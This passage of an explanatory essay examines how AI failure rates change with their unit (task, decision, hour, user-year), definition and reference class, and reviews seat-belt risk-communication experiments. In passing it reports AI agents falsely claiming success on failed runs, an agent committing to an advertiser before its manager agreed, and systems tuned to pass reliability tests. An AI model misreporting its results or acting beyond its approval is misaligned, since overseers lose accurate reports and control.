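# Which units should express AI reliability to users, and how the choice shifts trust

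## What a failure rate says and the units it can be stated in

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does its intended job over a stated period and under stated conditions. People usually express it as a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the amount of use, which can be measured in tasks, hours, decisions or users. The choice of unit for this denominator changes how large the rate looks, even though the system is the same. Developers, journalists and regulators use different units, and their readers have to decide from these figures how far to rely on a system.

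A hypothetical AI office assistant pays invoices, books travel and files forms. In 1 of every 1,000 tasks it makes a serious error, such as paying the wrong account. Its user gives it 10 tasks a day on 250 days a year. Each task takes the AI 6 minutes and contains 20 decisions, and a failed task contains exactly one wrong decision. These figures let us convert the failure rate per task into rates per decision, per hour of work and per year.

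| Unit | Failures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 in 1,000 | the starting assumption |
| Decision | 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 tasks × 20 decisions |
| Hour of running time | 1 in 100 hours | 1,000 tasks × 6 minutes |
| One user, one year | 2.5 expected | 2,500 tasks ÷ 1,000 |
| One user, 40-year career | 100 expected | 2.5 × 40 |
| Ten million users, one working day | 100,000 | 100 million tasks ÷ 1,000 |

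The two rows describe the same system doing the same work, but a failure rate of one in 20,000 sounds almost flawless, while 100,000 failures a day sounds like a scandal.

Some terms in the table need defining. A "decision" here is a choice the AI makes within a task, such as which account number to copy. In research on how people take advice from AI, the word usually means the user's decision to accept the result instead. An "hour" is an hour of the AI's running time. If a person would need an hour for each of these tasks, the same assistant fails once in 1,000 hours of human work. Evaluators count human hours when they publish "time horizons", the length of task at which an AI succeeds with a stated probability. The 2.5 failures a year is an average, so some users will have none. The chance of having at least one, called the cumulative risk, is calculated with a different formula.

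### The parts of a reliability figure

"One in 1,000" is short for a longer statement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For users, it helps to be more specific and state what counts as a failure, how severe it is, the unit, the reference class (the set of tasks and users used to calculate the rate) and the period.

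Changing only the definition of failure can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, gets 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right, so o4-mini is slightly better if failure means "no right answer". But o4-mini almost always answers and is wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer 52% and is wrong on 26%. If failure means "a wrong answer", o4-mini fails almost three times as often. Pan and colleagues would count a well-founded refusal to answer as reliable, and a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure. The second rule is much stricter than the standard most published scores use.

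Severity is harder to express in one number. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They weight an agent's violations of its constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium and high severity, then multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight. Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks, such as harmless slips, therefore get the same score (0.01) as high-severity violations in 1% of tasks, such as deleting a customer database. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and they exclude safety from their overall average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

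A count of failures becomes a rate only when you divide it by an amount of use, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with test drives of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, where a failure was a "disengagement", an exit from autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 disengagements, about four times Zoox's 58, but its cars had covered some 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000. Per 1,000 miles, Zoox had 0.593 disengagements, roughly seven times Waymo's 0.083. Neither figure is an accident rate, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave dangerously without anybody taking over. Collections of AI incident reports record failures but not exposure, the amount of use that produced them, so nobody can calculate a rate from these reports.

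The reference class matters most when a test is hard on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one set of safety scores from conversations that the company chose because its existing models were handling them badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A test can also be unrepresentative by accident. If the invented assistant's 1 in 1,000 came from a large firm with tidy supplier records, it would be a poor guide for a plumber who photographs receipts.

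The period matters because AI systems can change while keeping the same name. The AI startup Oumi ran SimpleQA questions through Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results, and found 85% of the answers correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model or its tools change. By that standard, the weakest entry in the table above is the 100 failures per career, because it assumes the same assistant for forty years.

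### Changing the definition and changing the unit

Changing the unit of a failure rate means dividing the same failures by something else, whereas changing the definition of failure alters which events are counted. The AI Overviews test has examples of both, and they are easy to confuse.

By Oumi's count, 91% of the later overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and also fully supported by the web pages they cited. Requiring support as well as correctness raises the failure rate from 9% to 61%, even though the unit is still one overview. The second rate can't be calculated from the first; someone had to check the sources. Changing the unit also changes the rate. The cited pages failed to support about 33% of individual claims, but 56% of the correct overviews lacked full support, because an overview makes several claims and fails if even one is unsupported.

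The test result reached the public in two further units. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, reports that the overviews are accurate "approximately 9 out of 10 times" and, in the next sentence, that they produce tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The second figure is the error rate multiplied by Google's search volume. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

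The multiplication assumes that every search shows an overview, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on only 13.7% of queries. At that share, the total drops to about 7 million wrong answers an hour, a seventh of the headline figure. The multiplication also assumes that people's searches resemble SimpleQA questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026), every question in that test had already stumped at least one AI model, so the failure rate runs high. Google also objected that the test does not reflect what people search for and that some of the test's official answers are wrong.

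Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version of it differ by no more than about 3%. This addresses Google's objection that some of the official answers are wrong, but not its objection that the questions differ from what people search for. Google seems to be right about the second. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used trending queries and found 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported, compared with a third in Oumi's study. The two studies checked claims by different methods, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole gap.

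Two error rates sometimes differ in both their unit and their definition of an error. A chart that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 models in August 2025 gives two such rates, measured on real ChatGPT traffic. For the older o3 model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The newer model's error rate is 2.8 times lower per claim and 4.6 times lower per response. Readers cannot tell from the chart how much of the difference between these two ratios comes from counting responses instead of claims, and how much from counting only major errors.

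### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief that the system will perform well. Reliance is what a person does: accepting, checking or overriding the AI's output, or handing over a job. The two often go together, but people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025), so a tired clerk may approve a batch of invoices that looks doubtful.

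Trust does not simply follow performance either. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people gave feedback to simulated systems whose accuracy never changed. Participants using a system that found objects in photographs thought it was getting worse, while those using one that sorted texts by topic thought it was getting better.

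Calibrated reliance means relying on the AI wherever its performance warrants it, and only there. If most of the invented assistant's failures involve new suppliers, a user who knows this shows calibrated reliance by letting routine invoices through unread and reading every payment to a new supplier. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, such as approving a payment to the wrong account. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, such as throwing out a correct travel booking and making it again by hand.

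Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, give a good reason not to maximise trust in an AI: when doctors trusted it more, they rejected fewer of its correct diagnoses but accepted more of its wrong ones. The doctors worked through a series of 30 written cases. For each one, they made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, settled on a final answer, learned the truth, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In cases where doctor and AI first disagreed, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. The groups were small, with 20 doctors per condition. The experiment also did not assign trust at random, so the doctors who were least sure of the medicine may have been both the most trusting and the easiest to mislead. I would be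 surprised if that explained the whole pattern, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

Which error is worse depends on the job. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) is about community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, and the patient gets the usual care. A worker who accepts an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. In an office, the time spent on caution matters more. Checking each of the invented assistant's tasks for one minute takes about 42 hours a year and catches at most 2.5 failures. Whether 17 hours of checking per failure is worthwhile depends on the size of the payments.

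Calibrated reliance is harder to measure than to define. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed measure. Ten of the studies look only at whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. By that measure, a user who accepts everything from the invented assistant without checking it relies on it appropriately 99.9% of the time. Another ten focus on cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right. This better tests whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it doesn't work when someone hands a whole task to an AI, because they never form a first answer.

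### Average rates and confidence in a single case

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over the reference class, and it doesn't help a user find the one task that went wrong. A user needs case-level confidence to do that, meaning a probability given with a single output, such as a 97% chance that this booking is right.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two properties that such probabilities should have. Calibration means that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right outputs get higher confidence than wrong ones. If the invented assistant gives every output 99.9% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but the user learns only the average. Suppose instead that it gives 100% confidence to 990 outputs, none of which fail, and 90% to the other ten, one of which fails. The average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the calibration is still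 perfect, but the user can now catch the failure by reading 10 outputs instead of 1,000.

In the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, a simulated AI was right on 71% of problems, and doctors working alone were right on 74%. Those averages give a doctor little reason to defer to the AI. But the AI also showed a confidence level beside each answer, ranging from 50% to 95%, that matched its real chance of being right. When it shows 95%, a doctor has good reason to defer to it, unless the doctor is just as sure of a different answer.

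Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service work, but not on a test of general web and file tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user may therefore be able to trust the stated confidence on average across many tasks and still have trouble identifying which ones failed. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

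## Converting one unit into another, and matching a unit to a decision

If an AI fails on a share p of its tasks and the failures are independent, it completes n tasks in a row without failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) applies this to five runs of a program that fails 10% of the time, where the chance of at least one failure is 41%. Adding the five risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a series with two failures twice.

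For the hypothetical office assistant, which fails on 1 task in 1,000, the formula gives a chance of at least one failure of 1% over a day of 10 tasks, 5% over a week of 50 and 92% over a year of 2,500. The chance passes 50% at the 693rd task, in the fourth month.

The expected number of failures is n × p, or 2.5 a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to convert a failure rate per query into a number of failures at a given query volume. The calculation requires only the right average failure rate and the right volume, and it holds even if failures cluster. The formula for cumulative risk, by contrast, requires the same p on every task, independent failures, and a known n.

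A constant p is a reasonable assumption for some risks. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who write information for patients, gives the example of the yearly chance of pregnancy with a particular contraceptive. The assumption is less reasonable for AI. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows, so a rate per message from short chats understates the risk in long ones. Researchers have also measured how an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next moment, changes during a task. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewrites and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several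 orders of magnitude.

### When failures cluster

Of the assumptions, independence causes the largest error when it is wrong. Suppose 10,000 people use the assistant. For 100 of them, who do some unusual kind of work, it fails 1 time in 10, and for the other 9,900 it never fails. The average is still 1 in 1,000, with 25,000 failures a year. But those 100 users get about 250 failures each, so only about 1% of all users meet a failure in a year, instead of the 92% expected under independence.

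Users also have reason to behave differently in the two situations. If failures are independent, a user has a 95% chance of getting through the first week without one, so a clean week gives them almost no information. If failures cluster as in the example, a user in the unlucky group would complete 50 tasks without a failure only about once in 200 tries, so one clean week is strong evidence of being in the safe group, as long as the work stays the same.

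Real data on clustering by user are scarce, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts the same kind of event in two units. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the people active in a given week. These signs describe users rather than AI failures, but the arithmetic is the same. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts use in mid-2025 at 2.5 billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users, or about 25 messages per user per week. If flagged messages fell on users at random, 0.25% of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI's 0.07% is less than a third of that. For signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same calculation gives 0.75% of users, but OpenAI found 0.15%. The inputs are rounded and come from different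 months, but rounding alone can't explain the gap. Some of it arises because some people send far more messages than others.

People also make the opposite mistake, reading a figure per person as a figure per use. Trevena and colleagues describe patients who hear that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a "30-50% chance" of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will have a problem, but some patients conclude that they will have one in 30% of their own sexual encounters.

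Failures cluster by task too. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated working day in an office job and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time, whereas independent failures would have given about 97% and 32%. The clustering is stronger in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), where an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded on 68% of attempts. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, compared with about 7 and 0 if failures were independent.

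This limits an obvious remedy, running a task again and comparing the results. Repetition catches random slips but does little about an error the AI makes every time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found many such errors when they gave three small language models thousands of variants of the same school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. In one problem for each model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the errors. One model kept going wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A majority vote over many attempts filtered out the random errors but left the systematic ones.

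When failures cluster within tasks, a per-task success rate can't be calculated from the per-decision rate alone. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested agents on computer work in which other agents gave misleading reports or held files that the agent needed. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the individual checks and 28.7% of whole tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed only 13.8% of the tasks, so calculating the task rate from the check rate would have given about half the actual figure. There is no standard correction, because clustering varied with task length. Failures clustered significantly for 11 of the 15 models on short tasks but were close to independent on long ones.

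### What each unit leaves out

Even where a conversion is sound, each unit drops something that a user may need.

| Unit | Leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Number of steps | At 1 wrong decision in 20,000, a task with 20 decisions fails 1 time in 1,000, and one with 2,000 decisions about 1 time in 10 |
| Task | Length of the task | Paying one invoice and closing the year's accounts each count as one task |
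| Hour of running time | Speed | An assistant that worked twice as fast would fail every 50 hours instead of every 100, with no more errors per task |
| One user, one year | Intensity of use | The chance of a failure is 92% at ten tasks a day and 22% at one |
| All users, one day | Differences between users | 100,000 failures could be one each for 100,000 people or ten each for 10,000 |

The oddest row is the one on speed, where a faster assistant looks worse per hour of running time even though its user gets the same work done with the same number of errors. None of the rows shows how severe the errors are.

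### When a check is worth its cost

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) asked users what more they wanted to know about checking. One wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." Another complained that having to check seems to defeat the purpose. A failure rate addresses both concerns only when combined with how much harm a failure would do and how much effort a check takes.

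Suppose that a failure of the invented assistant takes 600 minutes to fix and that a check which always catches it takes 2 minutes. The expected loss on an unchecked task is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6 minutes, so checking every task takes more time than it saves. Over a year, the expected loss is 1,500 minutes and the checks would take 5,000. A user who hears "25 hours lost every year" may feel that it is time to start checking, but both the loss and the checking time have been multiplied by 2,500, so the answer is the same. Checking every task would save time if the failure rate were above 1 in 300, if a failure took more than 2,000 minutes to fix, or if a check took less than 0.6 minutes.

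The yearly figure is useful for deciding on safeguards that are maintained all year. If the user can prevent a yearly loss of 1,500 minutes by spending 500 minutes a year keeping a list of approved accounts with the bank, the list saves 1,000 minutes a year. The same comparison works per task (0.2 minutes against 0.6), but someone deciding about a single invoice is unlikely to think of setting up such a list.

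An average can also hide checks that are worth making. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 50 payments to new suppliers and 1 in 5,000 other tasks, and new-supplier payments make up 4% of the work. The overall failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Checking the 100 new-supplier payments takes 200 minutes a year and catches two failures, which saves 1,200 minutes. Splitting the reference class shows the user that these checks are worthwhile, which changing the unit would not do.

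Checks can miss errors, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time spent looking. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and does harm equivalent to 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the worker should check for about 11.5 minutes longer for each tenfold rise in the error rate.

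In the model, a well-informed worker keeps looking until the remaining chance of an error falls to 0.85% and then stops, so errors get through at 0.85% whether the AI is wrong 2% of the time or 20%. A better AI reduces the time spent checking but not the rate of errors that get through, until it is good enough to leave unchecked. The exact result depends on the exponential search, and Lijo found that it fails for other detection curves.

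In the same example, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time later lost to missed errors. This holds if the AI is unreliable enough that even the over-trusting worker does some checking. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable loses only 7 minutes. Confusing units can easily produce misjudgments this large. The invented assistant's per-decision rate, for example, is 20 times lower than its per-task rate.

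Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up the nine figures in a short financial brief. Its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When the reviewer was told that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was told the true rate, it let none through. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. The test covers one model following the penalties in its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people, but it does isolate the mechanism: the reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so all the harm came from making fewer lookups.

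The time and money needed to check an AI's answer vary more than users' guides usually allow for. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms the burden of checking, rather than the frequency of errors, limits the use of AI. Copying fields out of a document is easy to verify, so a tool can pay for itself even when someone reviews everything. In work that rests on judgement, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, and the saving disappears. The burden also differs between users. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists patchy internet connections, paywalled journals and expensive mobile data among the things that make answers slower and more expensive to verify in poorer regions. If the 2-minute check took someone 10 minutes, the break-even failure rate would rise from 1 in 300 to 1 in 60, so two people could read the same figure and rightly act differently.

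### Losses that do not average out

The sums so far assume that losses simply add up. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson considered someone who minds losses more than equal gains. A colleague had refused to bet on one coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose, but was willing to take a hundred such bets because he thought the law of averages would make a gain almost certain. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to. Such a person would refuse the last bet, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first.

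The condition about wealth matters. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets can be consistent with expected utility. Whelan (2024) found in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that, for one common kind of preference, this depends on whether the person's wealth is above a threshold. For an AI user, the total can therefore matter when failures would change the user's financial position. A small firm might survive one misdirected payment in a year but not two. If failures are independent, the chance of at least two in 2,500 tasks is 71%. A per-task average doesn't show this risk, which the firm should care about even if the average loss looks tolerable.

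Cumulative figures are most clearly useful for irreversible losses. An hour saved elsewhere makes up for a wasted hour, but some losses can't be offset this way. Suppose that in 1 task in a million the assistant destroys the only copy of a firm's accounts. The chance of this happening is 0.25% in a year and about 10% over a 40-year career. As with driving without a seat belt, a small risk each time adds up. A 2-minute check on each task would be worthwhile only if the accounts were worth 2 million minutes, or roughly 17 years of full-time work. The sensible response is a backup, which makes the loss recoverable, and the cumulative figure shows why it is worth the trouble.

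Many losses of this kind in office work are undramatic. In one task from Barres and colleagues, the agent plays a television programming director whose schedule has changed at short notice. In two of three runs, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already read it. A score that requires only one success in three runs would still count this task as solved.

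Samuelson also pointed out that an insurer becomes safer when more owners share the risk, not when it insures more ships. A developer with ten million users can treat a rare disaster as a predictable cost, but the user who suffers it cannot, unless insurance or a guarantee spreads the loss.

### Which unit serves which choice

Someone reading an AI's summary of a contract decides claim by claim what to look up. The natural unit is the per-decision rate, here the share of claims that are wrong, because the reader can weigh the chance that a claim is wrong against the effort of checking it. A rate per summary is far less useful. A reader who knows that half of all summaries contain a mistake still can't tell whether a flawed summary of thirty claims has one wrong claim or fifteen. Where the AI can provide it, case-level confidence, meaning its confidence in each particular claim, is better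 than either rate.

A manager deciding whether to hand over a kind of task, such as paying invoices, needs the per-task failure rate for that kind, because the AI returns finished tasks, however many decisions each one takes. That rate has to be measured on similar work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends sorting test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class occurs in real use. For a firm where 40% of the assistant's tasks were payments to new suppliers, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 120. Results can differ widely between kinds of work. Across the models Barres and colleagues tested, agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness.

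For a monthly task such as payroll, the manager also needs what Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency, meaning that the agent either succeeds every time it repeats the task or fails every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

To act on the per-task rate, a user still needs to know how long an error takes to fix. Lijo re-analysed an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-percentage-point rise in errors gives 47 minutes saved per extra error, so handing over this kind of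 task saves time only if somebody can catch and undo a wrong answer in less than that.

Hours are especially useful when an agent works unattended, because the user has to choose how long to leave it alone and damage can grow until somebody checks. At one failure in 100 hours of running time, the invented assistant would have an 11% chance of failing at least once in a 12-hour night and a 45% chance over a 60-hour weekend. The hours here must be the agent's running time, not the time a person would need for the same work.

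*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) suggests that users can't count on agents to report their own failures. The 16 models it tested falsely claimed success in 27% of runs in trouble-free simulated settings and in 61% of runs in settings that combined several hazards, such as software faults and planted instructions. In most runs that ended in the wrong state, the agent reported success. The hazards also made other failures more common, so an hourly failure rate measured in a trouble-free test environment is a poor guide to the rate in an environment with hazards.

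A buyer deciding whether to adopt a tool for several years compares the yearly costs of licences, training, insurance and backups with the time saved and the failures expected in a year. That comparison needs the expected number of failures per year and, for any loss the buyer couldn't absorb, the cumulative risk as well. Both depend on how much the buyer uses the tool, so a supplier can publish the per-task rate and an example, but not a yearly figure that is right for everyone. A yearly figure doesn't necessarily lead to more caution, because the time saved also adds up.

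Whoever allows a product on the market is responsible for failures across all its users. A failure that occurs in one task in ten million will probably never happen to a particular user, even over a career of 100,000 tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, it happens ten times a day on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. A count of failures across all users is the right basis for deciding how much testing to demand, how many complaints to prepare for and who should pay for the damage, though it is a poor basis for one person's decision to check an invoice.

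### How much testing a rare-failure claim needs

Claims about rare failures take many trials to support. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs this probability to be 5% or less, which requires n to be at least about 3 ÷ p. Supporting "under 1 in 1,000" therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and "under 1 in 100,000" takes about 300,000. If one failure occurs, the second claim requires about 474,000 trials in total.

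Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it because "no serious adverse effects were seen" does not show that a drug is safe. After 300 patients without a reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using this limit to label a side effect nobody observed in the trials can make it look more common than it is.

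The amount of testing should depend on the decision. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer's break-even error rate was 4.5%. Only about 67 clean drafts are needed to show that a model's error rate is below that, and the drafting model produced 140 briefs without a natural error, so review was unnecessary at those stakes. For the invented assistant, with a break-even rate of 1 in 300, a user would need about 900 clean tasks. But an assistant that fails 1 time in 1,000 has only a 41% chance of completing 900 tasks without a failure. Most users who ran this test would therefore fail to clear an assistant whose failure rate was low enough, after spending 1,800 minutes on checks to avoid an expected loss of 1,500 minutes a year. A developer or an independent tester who can pool many people's tasks should run this test instead.

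Reliability is hard to demonstrate when failures are rare enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of their cases, in which a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that testers could count crashes instead. Crashes are so much more common that about 1 million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Bishop assumes that seat belts and airbags will keep stopping most crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes requires far fewer miles, but it changes the definition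 of failure, and the result applies to deaths only if that assumption holds.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes more trials than setting an upper limit on it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10 million trials. Because failures cluster on certain inputs, they first learn which inputs cause trouble, test those heavily, and then correct for the over-sampling. This cut the number of trials by a factor of up to 156. The method works only when the tester can describe the whole range of inputs in advance, which is possible for a mathematics problem whose numbers vary but not for office work.

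Clustered failures can badly mislead anyone who relies on failure-free trials. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 users do the work that trips up the assistant. A pilot with 100 randomly chosen users has a 37% chance of including none of them. It would then record 250,000 tasks in a year without a failure, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 83,000, when the true average is 1 in 1,000. Because the pilot had only 100 independent users, the strongest claim it supports is that fewer than 3% of users are affected. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also warns that developers may have tuned a system to pass the test meant to prove its reliability.

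Aircraft certification suggests a way to avoid impossible amounts of testing. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet in the next six.

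An AI tool could spread in the same way. If 1,000 users like the invented assistant's had access first, they would give it 300,000 tasks in 30 working days, and at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 about three of those tasks would fail. These users would have to do the same mix of work as later users, and someone would have to check whether each task had failed.

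## Experiments on how people read risks per trip, per year and per lifetime

Anyone who knows how many trips a person takes in a lifetime can convert between the risk per trip and the risk per lifetime. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people respond to both figures in the same way. Most of their experiments concern car accidents, contraceptives and the side effects of medicines.

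### Seat belts in 1978

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most people knew that belts worked, and advertising campaigns had failed to change this. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the risk per trip is too low to worry anybody getting into a car. They estimated that about 1 person-trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Every safe trip without a belt further discourages use, because the motorist saves a little effort and comes to no harm.

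Part of their evidence came from an earlier experiment on insurance. Players of a farm-management game could insure against five hazards, each with an expected loss of about $495, for a premium of $500. Of the players, 73% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. Traditional economic theory predicts the reverse, since people can absorb the small loss themselves. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people protect themselves against likely losses and tend to ignore unlikely ones, however large. If that is right, stating a tiny risk over a long period might make the probability high enough for people to act on. The researchers report that considering a longer period had already led people in their laboratory to insure against rare threats.

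To test this with seat belts, they assumed 800 trips a year for 50 years, or 40,000 trips, which gives a cumulative probability of about 0.01 for a fatal accident and 0.33 for at least one disabling injury. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to see the risk in one form or the other. Beforehand, the two groups did not differ in how often they wore belts or how effective they thought belts were.

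| | Risk per trip | Risk over 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 3.5 million | about 0.01 |
| Disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.33 |
| Argument shown with the figures | Belts are "just not necessary" | Belts are "quite important" |
| Expected to change their own belt use | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or airbags | 54% | 78% |

The third row shows a serious flaw in the experiment. People who saw the risk per trip also read that wearing a belt was unlikely to be worth the effort, while those who saw the lifetime risk read that it was likely to be. The gap between the 10% and 39% who planned to change their habits could therefore come from the unit, the argument or both. To separate the unit from the argument, the experiment needed two more groups, one with the per-trip odds and the argument for belts and one with the lifetime odds and the argument against. Showing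 the figures with no argument would also have worked.

A further comparison in the same study doesn't show whether the lifetime figures were more persuasive in themselves. All participants eventually saw both sets of figures with their arguments, and 80% found the lifetime version more convincing. But only that version argued for seat belts, and the participants already knew something about them.

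Slovic and colleagues were not sure that the new attitudes would last or change how drivers behaved, because drivers would keep learning from each safe trip that they could do without a belt. They also thought that drivers and safety officials were both partly right. Any rise in belt use is certain to save lives over the millions of trips an official considers, but the single trip a driver considers will almost certainly end safely.

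### The follow-up with a hidden observer

Four years later, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) tested the idea for the American road-safety agency in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, this time measuring behaviour. They divided 285 people aged 18 to 23 into eight groups of about 36.

Four of the groups saw or heard a mock television or radio spot in which an announcer tells three sceptical drivers that each trip is relatively safe, but that one in three of them will be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving. Two of the versions also asked the audience to promise to wear seat belts, a request several participants found childish. A fifth, "saturation" group received all four versions and then telephoned 16 times over the next month to hear the message again. The remaining groups saw a film of crash survivors praising their seat belts, a film about drunk driving,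 or nothing.

All participants answered questionnaires before the message, just after it and a month later. A parking attendant, whose stated job was to direct visitors to their spaces, recorded who was wearing a seat belt on arrival and departure.

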